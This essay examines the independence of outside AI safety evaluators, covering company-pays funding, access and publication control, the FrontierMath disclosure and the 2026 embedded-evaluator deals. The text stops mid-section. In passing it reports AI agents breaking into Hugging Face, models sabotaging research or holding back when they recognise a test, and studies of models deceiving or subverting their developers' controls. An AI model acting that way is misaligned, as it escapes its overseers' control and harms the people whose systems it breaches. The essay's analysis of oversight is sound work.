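# Independence of AI safety evaluators: commercial, governmental and philanthropic conflicts of interest compared

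## What independence means for an AI safety evaluator

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews the company's claims about their safety. The AI companies discussed here develop the most capable general-purpose models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The evaluator may be a nonprofit, a firm or a public body. The public usually learns of its findings from a system card, the document an AI company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and sometimes from the evaluator's own report.

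AI safety evaluators drew little attention until September 2026. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea, and President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and to whom they would report. To call an evaluator independent, one has to specify from whom and in which decisions. An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company may still need the company's permission to see a model, and a government body may share its government's interest in a domestic industry.

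### Tests, reviews and audits

A capability test measures what a model can do. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios, in hacking or biology for example, and analyse its responses. Other tests check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a company that learns its model is a capable hacker may train it to refuse certain tasks, test it again, and then decide whether to release it or postpone.

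In a review of a risk report, an outsider judges whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion that some risk is low. The nonprofit METR did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The reviewer might not run any tests.

An audit is broader than either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification here means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. The auditor examines the whole organisation, including its governance, its information security and the models it uses only internally. According to the paper, auditing in this full sense did not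 yet exist as of December 2025, though it counts METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could supply such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a reason for caution about the paper's case for more demand, but it does little to weaken the definitions.

The difference between testing an AI system and reviewing evidence about it matters for independence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, argues that generating evidence and analysing it require very different skills, and that the literature on AI auditing too often fails to distinguish them. Its author expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts relevant to a risk, with the company reporting the rest. If so, a reviewer depends on the company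 for most of her evidence, whoever pays her.

### Why companies want, or need, outsiders

Company staff know their models best, but Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons to involve outsiders. First, close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and a newcomer with different expertise may notice problems the team no longer notices. Second, a company has to decide when its own model is too risky to release while it competes to release models quickly, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An evaluator that works with several companies can also compare them, which no single company can do well.

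There is some evidence that outsiders find things. The same paper reports that tests by the UK and US government institutes before release identified safety issues that the companies then addressed. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, describes a different sort of contribution: a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was competitive on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, but slipped on a set of tests that the US institute had fixed in advance and held back. A held-out test makes it hard for a company to train towards the questions or to report only its good scores. (An American agency that tests a Chinese competitor has an interest of its own, so this is not a perfectly clean example.)

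Reporting on social harms shows a similar pattern. An ICML 2026 paper listed by the research centre MCML found that companies' own reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, while third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. According to the paper, however, only the companies can report with authority on matters such as where their training data came from.

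The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, describes the purpose more modestly. It says third-party assessment can, "in appropriate contexts", confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards and add expertise that complements internal work. The phrase does not specify who decides which contexts are appropriate.

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still run a poor test and get a wrong result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific setting of the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly constructed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This is roughly what happens when an outsider's name lends credibility to work the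 outsider could not do properly.

### Nonprofits, firms and public bodies

Andrew Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (evaluators that a public authority would license or designate).

Four of the most prominent evaluators are usually grouped as nonprofits. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive or scheme against their users. Transluce researches AI systems and how to oversee them, and SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology. METR describes itself as a nonprofit, and NPR describes Transluce and SecureBio that way. Apollo's legal form is less clear, because CNBC names it with METR and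 Transluce in a group that "mostly" operates as nonprofits.

Irregular is a security company that evaluated the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Vals AI is a company that benchmarks models on professional work such as law and finance. Accenture, by contrast, is a global consulting firm. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access inside Anthropic.

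The two main public bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both were founded as "AI Safety Institutes", the name older reports use. Microsoft signed agreements with both in May 2026 to have its models tested for risks to national security and public safety, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*.

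An evaluator's legal form is a poor guide to who has leverage over it. METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, but it also lists UK AISI as a supporter and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It reports no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies. It therefore has different kinds of ties to philanthropists, to two governments (counting the European Union as one) and to the companies it assesses.

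### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as income or loyalty, could unduly influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator who owns shares in the company she tests has a conflict even if her report is scrupulous and harsh.

Bias is a systematic skew in judgement. It can come from a conflict of interest, but it can also arise without one, as when everyone on a team trained in the same research tradition and worries about the same few dangers. Fraud requires intent, as when an evaluator knowingly reports a test that never took place. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list threats to an assessor's independence, including heavy reliance on one company's contracts, equity in that company and the prospect of a later job there. They argue that any of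 these can weaken scrutiny without anyone committing fraud. Hiring honest evaluators therefore does not resolve a conflict of interest. For the same reason, rules on conflicts apply beforehand, through disclosure, the sale of shares or recusal (keeping the conflicted person out of the work), whereas penalties for fraud come afterwards and need proof.

Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that an AI company's influence can push findings towards alarm, although most writers assume it pushes them towards leniency. A finding that a model plans and schemes alarmingly well also advertises the model, and a company that wants to be seen as close to human-level AI may gain from it. Companies can boost such results through the access they grant and what they feature in system cards. On this view, a frightening result does not prove that the evaluator is independent. Leicht's argument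 concerns incentives, though, and a company still has obvious reasons to dislike a finding that delays a release.

An evaluator is independent in fact if nothing influences its judgement, and independent in appearance if no circumstances would make an informed outsider doubt that judgement. Outsiders can hardly ever observe independence in fact, because they would have to know what the evaluator would have written under other circumstances. Rules therefore mostly address appearance, but a rule strict enough to remove every doubt might also disqualify most of the people able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

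*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, proposes that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts. Leading AI companies should not own or govern them, they should have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and no payment or reward should depend on their findings. Whether Accenture meets the commercial condition depends on what counts as "significant", since it also works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's tools. The ownership condition would also rule out OpenAI and Anthropic as evaluators of each other's models. They have assessed the safety of each other's models, and although each was external to the other, they were also rivals.

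Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, thinks the Forum's members themselves fail the test of appearance. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an association of twelve organisations with overlapping funders and board members. For example, a METR board member was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. An informed outsider could reasonably count such ties against the members. To show that they also lack independence in fact, a critic would need a finding that came out differently because of the ties.

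### Six decisions where influence can enter

An interest matters when it influences a decision. The six decisions to watch in an evaluation are which evaluator to use, which tests to run, what access to grant, how to judge ambiguous results, what to publish, and how to act on the findings. Different parties may control these decisions.

An evaluator's independence depends first on who chooses it, and at present the AI company usually does. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a market in which evaluations happen mainly when companies opt in or ask for them, and in which companies choose and pay for their evaluations. Because a company can hire a different evaluator next time, every evaluator has a reason to be lenient to win repeat business, even if the company never asks for leniency.

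The choice of tests limits what an evaluation can find. Brundage and colleagues found that current assessments concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, and pay comparatively little attention to a company's governance or safety culture. They want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating an approach the company has already picked. Whoever develops or funds the tests may also influence an evaluation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one can blur. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, reports that the UK and US government institutes used benchmarks it had paid for when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

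Access covers the version of the model, the internal information and the time that an evaluator gets. Most evaluators can only send a model queries and read its answers, which is called black-box access. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. A short test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, but readers who see only the result may not realize this.

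The evaluator then has to judge what the results mean. If a model fails a hacking task, it may lack the skill, the evaluator may have given it poor tools, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Another week of work might show which explanation is right, so the evaluator has to decide whether to do that work and how firmly to word the conclusion in the meantime. Influence is probably harder to detect here than in the other five decisions, because each option is defensible and evaluators may not notice their own bias. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results, which reduces the scope for convenient interpretations but doesn't eliminate it.

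Independence also depends on who controls publication. An evaluator may publish its work in full, the AI company may summarise the work in its system card, or a contract may give the company a redaction right, the power to remove information from the evaluator's public report. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, so readers cannot contact them with questions.

After an evaluator reports its findings, the company may repair the model, delay it or release it anyway, and it may or may not invite the evaluator back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for operating conditions, cannot address how the prospect of future access may influence an evaluator's current findings. METR acknowledged this kind of pressure in one report, disclosing that its work with unreleased models and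 its free use of company products give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies cordial.

Who funds an evaluator only partly determines its independence, because different organizations can control different decisions about its work. A foundation that pays every salary at an evaluator may influence which risks the staff study but have no say over their access to models, while an AI company that pays nothing can still withhold a model.

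### Who conducts and funds the evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) provides the broadest count so far of who evaluates frontier AI. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, the AI companies did 68% (about 353) internally, and others did the remaining 166 or so. The cards identify few outside evaluators, and the same ones recur from company to company. In some cases, the companies fund the evaluators that help assess them.

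The funding comes largely from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In a small field, some funders would recur even if funding were allocated at random, but the observed concentration exceeded what chance alone would produce by a statistically significant margin.

Comparing the result with chance is a weak test. Funders specialise, and a foundation that worries about AI risk will naturally support several organisations in the field, so few people would have expected a random spread. A statistically significant difference may also be small. The result does support the claim that evaluators who appear separate may share a funder, whose priorities or withdrawal could affect several of them at once. Counting funding links cannot show whether any funder has changed a finding.

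The mapping also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed funders might be new, which would make the field less concentrated than it looks, or they might be the same few. The count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as weeks of expert testing, so the 68% does not measure the companies' share of the scrutiny that mattered.

### What reports disclose about the evaluator

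An evaluator's report usually gives readers little information for judging the evaluator's independence. The April 2025 version of *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 evaluation reports that AI companies and outside organisations produced on leading models between 2023 and 2025. It scores each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine points, including "integrity", which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid.

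| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 |
| How the evaluators carried it out | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid (integrity) | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave details on the selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts. Even those mostly described the terms for people who supplied human comparison scores rather than for the core evaluation team. Seven specified the access and resources available. Twelve gave some account of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, where a reader would look for past employers and other ties.

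All three reports that scored above zero on integrity came from AI companies, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the government institutes all scored zero. Staufer and colleagues graded how fully a report described the process, not how well anyone had conducted it, so a zero is not evidence of a compromised test. But readers had to take the independence of these outside evaluators on trust. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the paper reviewed, only 8 called for disclosure on integrity and only 2 for disclosure of the auditors' access and resources.

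Those reports date from early 2025 at the latest, and some evaluators have since become more open. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy and commits to disclosing in its assessments any conflict it has not removed. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, which includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's account of its four days with Astra comes from an AEF-1 disclosure. Both practices are voluntary. As late as September 2026, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

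## When the AI company pays the evaluator

In the company-pays model, an AI company chooses and pays its own evaluator. Credit-rating agencies work under a similar model, called "issuer-pays". OpenAI described its version in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as subsidised use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI commits not to make any payment depend on the results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators still hope for repeat business.

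### From choosing an evaluator to renewing the contract

Few organisations can test advanced AI models rigorously and securely, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. An AI company therefore has less room than it would in a larger market to choose an evaluator known for mild conclusions. The shortage also gives a capable evaluator some bargaining power, because the company cannot easily replace it. But only a handful of companies build these models, so losing one as a customer could cost a small evaluator much of its income.

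The two sides then agree on a scope and a fee. The company often starts by listing what it wants tested. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including allowing time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It is reasonable for a buyer to describe what it wants, and the company may well know best where its risks lie. But the scope can also keep outsiders from running experiments themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, then invited outsiders to review the methods and results. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat the work. It changed the procedure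 in response to the reviewers' comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. But the reviewers could not find anything that only a new experiment would have revealed.

The fee structure can also discourage an evaluator from investigating an ambiguous result. An evaluator on a fixed fee does the extra week of work at its own expense, while one paid by the hour has to ask the client for more money to look for unfavorable findings.

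The contract excerpts that OpenAI published call the evaluator a "Supplier" and require it to submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The review also lets OpenAI read the findings while it is deciding whether to hire the evaluator again.

Critics worry most about the last step, renewal. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

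### An illustration of when leniency pays

The figures here are invented. Suppose an evaluator has an ambiguous result that it could word harshly or leniently, and that the client would prefer the lenient wording. Looking only at money, leniency pays when

gain in renewal probability × value of future business > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose the evaluator earns a margin of $200,000 a year from this client, starting next year, and each year's money is worth 0.9 times the previous year's. The factors 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9, so the future business is worth $1.8 million today. If a lenient report raises the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, the report's leniency is worth $540,000 to the evaluator. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone later shows the report was too lenient, which would cost the evaluator $5 million in other business. The expected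 loss is $250,000, so the evaluator's expected net gain from leniency is $290,000.

Different safeguards work on different parts of this sum:

| Safeguard | Input it changes | Effect on the example, other inputs held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the evaluator | Gain in renewal probability | Leniency stops paying below about 14 points |
| A limit of three more years with the same client | Value of future business | Falls to about $488,000, so leniency gains only $146,000 |
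| A ban on selling the client other services | Value of future business | Keeps consulting or sales income out of the sum |
| Fuller publication, or a second evaluator who checks the work | Chance of exposure | Leniency stops paying above 10.8% |
| Legal liability, or loss of a licence | Cost of exposure | Leniency stops paying above $10.8 million |

Banning fees that depend on the result changes none of these inputs. The ban is worthwhile because it stops the client from adding a bonus on top of the $540,000, but the evaluator still gains from renewal. An evaluator that refuses all fees removes its cash margin from the calculation, though it may want other things from the company, such as free use of its models.

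The chance of exposure is probably the hardest number to estimate. A lenient report is exposed only if the model later does something the evaluator should have caught and outsiders can tell that the evaluator had reason to suspect it. A report that plays down a real danger may never be exposed if the danger doesn't materialise.

The sum also leaves out honesty, which is a large omission because many people who evaluate AI models do so out of worry about them. It leaves out the customers a strict evaluator might win, too, since a company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims gains little from an evaluator known to be lenient. The illustration describes a pressure and how to reduce it, but it doesn't show how often evaluators give in. The pressure doesn't always favour reassurance either. If the client prefers an impressive and frightening result, as Leicht suggested some do, the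 same sum rewards exaggeration.

### One job, one client and other business

A fee for a single job is the mildest of the financial ties. If the evaluator never expects to work for the company again, a fixed fee gives it no reason to please the company once the contract is signed. Some pressure remains, because other AI companies might read the report and use it to decide whom to hire.

Dependence on one client is more serious. Losing one of ten equal clients cuts an evaluator's income by a tenth, but losing its only client may force it to close. The illustration understates this because it treats every dollar alike, although the dollars an organisation needs to stay open matter more than the rest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable, and propose rotating assessors after a set period, which corresponds to the three-year limit in the table.

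Other services to the same client can matter more than the evaluation itself. Suppose the evaluator's parent company also earns a margin of $2 million a year by selling or promoting the AI company's products. On the same assumptions, that business is worth $18 million. If a lenient report raised the chance of keeping it by three percentage points, the parent would gain another $540,000. Even if the parent cared little about losing the evaluation contract, it could still have a strong interest in what the evaluators write. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron, whose accounts it audited, is the usual cautionary example.

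Accenture's agreement with Anthropic has this structure. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team working inside Anthropic. The team will evaluate Anthropic's models, try to provoke them into misbehaving, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years, but they have not presented that figure as Accenture's fee.

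Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, citing the work's importance and urgency, but says that in the long term the money should come "from pooled or government sources". The main point of Stanciuc's article, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), is the tension between the payment and this preference. Anthropic was at least open about it, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

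The other business between the two firms is older and looks large. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to get access to Anthropic's coding tool. The firms also planned a joint offering for corporate clients. Accenture now also promotes Cyber.AI, a security product the two firms launched together. If a harsh evaluation of Claude became public, Accenture would have to explain it to the customers it is recommending Claude to.

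More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators must have no other significant business with the company. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition, given its dedicated practice and 30,000 trained staff.

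Accenture is a global consulting firm that can survive the loss of one evaluation contract, and it has a reputation with thousands of other clients to protect, which in the illustration means a higher cost of exposure. The agreement is also not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's expectation that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, which would reduce Accenture's dependence on Anthropic as an evaluation client. But that would not address the sales partnership. The obvious remedy would be to strictly separate Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude, and to make the evaluators' pay and promotion independent of the partnership.

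In a summary of its work with independent evaluators, Anthropic reported that it has since given employee-like access to a team from METR as well. METR takes no such fees, so Anthropic will have both a paid and an unpaid evaluator examining it. If the two examined the same questions and published separately, readers could compare their conclusions, which no one can do now.

### Whether evaluators should charge

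Apollo Research argues openly for payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It combines this with four rules:

- It does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It does not take miscellaneous grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
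- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
- It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones, which pay people for their work. It considers fees the sensible arrangement until other mechanisms become promising. It also insists on market value. A price far above that would be a gift from the company, and a price far below it would mean that the evaluator or its donors were subsidising the company. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, says in *Funders* that avoiding such a subsidy is a reason it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. But with so few buyers and sellers, nobody can say with much confidence what the market price of an AI safety evaluation is.

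The rule against outside grants and investments ties the money to a specific piece of work. But none of the four rules limits how much of Apollo's income may come from one client, restricts what else Apollo may sell to that client, or commits Apollo to publishing its fees. The rules therefore barely reduce the renewal incentive described in the illustration.

The opposing view is that evaluators should refuse the money. METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform that hosts AI models. Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "true third-party evaluation" requires true independence, "financially and otherwise". Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that, without government oversight, evaluators could start rubber-stamping to keep AI companies' business. Refusing payment also has a practical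 advantage over a conflict-of-interest policy, because outsiders can check far more easily whether an evaluator took a fee than whether the fee influenced it.

If an evaluator refuses the company's fee, someone else has to pay. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour a pooled fund, describe philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for a system that can grow. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC wrote about it. Refusing a fee also doesn't secure good working conditions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI initially gave METR's team two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

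The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because hardly anyone in it defends the company-pays model as a permanent solution. Apollo and Anthropic both present it as something to use until a better system exists. The question is whether evaluation can wait for that system, and whether evaluators that grow up on company fees will later want to give them up. I'd expect—

though the evidence either way is thin—that an organisation built around fees will find them hard to replace.

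Apollo Research's record offers a little evidence that an evaluator can charge its clients and still report unwelcome findings. Its *Scheming research* lists its assessments by client. In February 2026 Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and outperformed human baselines on those tasks. On the same date it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that only wanted to please its clients would probably have given one. Two cases prove little, however, and OpenAI may not have minded the sabotage finding much, because it also implies that the model is capable.

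### For-profit evaluators and their investors

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in early 2026. It said demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised a first investment round, led by the venture firm 50Y with nine other investors, to build a product business. Philanthropists still support its governance work and part of its research.

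*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Apollo's product Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and blocks undesirable actions. Apollo planned to sell it first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, and some of those could be companies whose models Apollo evaluates. This would give Apollo a second reason to keep them happy. But a finding that agents deceive their users also makes a monitoring product easier to sell. Apollo's interest in Watcher could therefore bias it towards leniency with a particular client and towards alarm about AI agents in general.

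To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the seat. He can object and ask questions, but he cannot outvote the other two directors.

Commercial evaluation is growing quickly. Vals AI's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that the company had grown from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors expect revenue to grow, and AI companies are among an evaluator's most obvious customers.

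An investor in an evaluator may also hold shares in an AI company. That investor gains when the evaluator wins business but loses when a harsh report delays the AI company's product, and the stake in the AI company may well be larger. The investor could influence the evaluator through a board seat or the next funding round. Apollo named its investors, so outsiders can look into their other holdings, but its four published rules cover investments by the companies it evaluates, not investors who also hold shares in those companies. An evaluator can also hold shares itself. Epoch AI discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio.

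The AI company can also be a potential buyer of the evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internal workings of AI models, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent. Still, the owners of any evaluator in that position know that a client could make them rich by buying the firm, and rules about fees would not address this conflict of interest.

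### The FrontierMath case

Company money can also affect a test before anyone runs it. Epoch AI worked with outside mathematicians to build FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems, for measuring what models can do in advanced mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

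Epoch presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before the announcement, but received it only ahead of the December launch of OpenAI's new model, o3. OpenAI used the benchmark to demonstrate o3, reporting that the model solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed OpenAI's support on 20 December, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. Epoch did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

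Those facts came out in January 2025, after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said that most of the contributing mathematicians had believed their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, but OpenAI could read the problems that would be used to test its models.

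Epoch's explanations of the secrecy differ slightly. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, who wrote that the organisation was "contractually limited" in what it could say and should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition. Epoch later clarified that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention an AI company but could not name it. In that case, the contract explains why the public didn't hear about OpenAI, but Epoch was responsible for many contributors not knowing that any AI company was involved.

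Two safeguards were supposed to keep the test fair. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch planned a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. *bruce's Shortform* pointed out that the holdout set did not exist yet when the controversy began. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. When OpenAI announced o3, the protection against training on the answers was therefore a verbal promise from the company with the most to gain from a high score. OpenAI denied having used the data to guide o3's development, and nothing in the episode shows that it did, but outsiders had no way to check.

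Epoch changed its disclosure practices afterwards. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both from the outset. It also contacted existing contributors individually. Epoch now publishes a list of its work for companies, which includes evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026. The list gives amounts for donations but not for paid work, so readers can see that OpenAI is a repeat client but not how much Epoch depends on it. Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. Philanthropic funders have paid for some later work on FrontierMath.

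### OpenAI's agreements with assessors in late 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI said it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, CNBC reported. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, later wrote that he had watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed, since Sam Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni has a dispute with his former employer, but his account fits the agreements that followed.

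OpenAI announced those agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed with four organisations, each with its own task:

| Assessor | Task | Length, audience or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
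| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; both sides intend a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals to find and fix problems during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Transluce will write its first report while a longer assessment with broader access is only an intention, and METR's second assessment is under discussion. Planning ahead is reasonable, and METR has no fee at stake, but OpenAI can still decide on further work after seeing how the first engagement went. Zvi thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. This seems right, since work used mainly by the client's own engineers is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

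OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that in other fields usually means a wait before someone moves between an overseer and the firm it oversees. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they talk to. The magazine disclosed a conflict of its own, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Several safety researchers were also critical, telling NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

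The contracts do give the assessors some room to complain. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo calls essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo spoke up even though an evaluator hoping for more work from OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep quiet, but its complaint did not get it the access it lacked.

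## When the AI company controls access and publication

METR takes no payment from the AI companies it assesses, but any of them can still shut it out or limit what it publishes. For METR, the value of future access replaces the value of future business in the earlier calculation of when an evaluator gains from leniency. Nobody can put a dollar figure on that access, but it is probably worth a great deal to an organisation that exists to study the most advanced models.

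### Free use, early access and time

METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels each by the company's involvement. Nineteen were partnerships, including every assessment of an American model. The other three, labelled "No company involvement", covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen series, which anyone can download and which METR could therefore test without permission.

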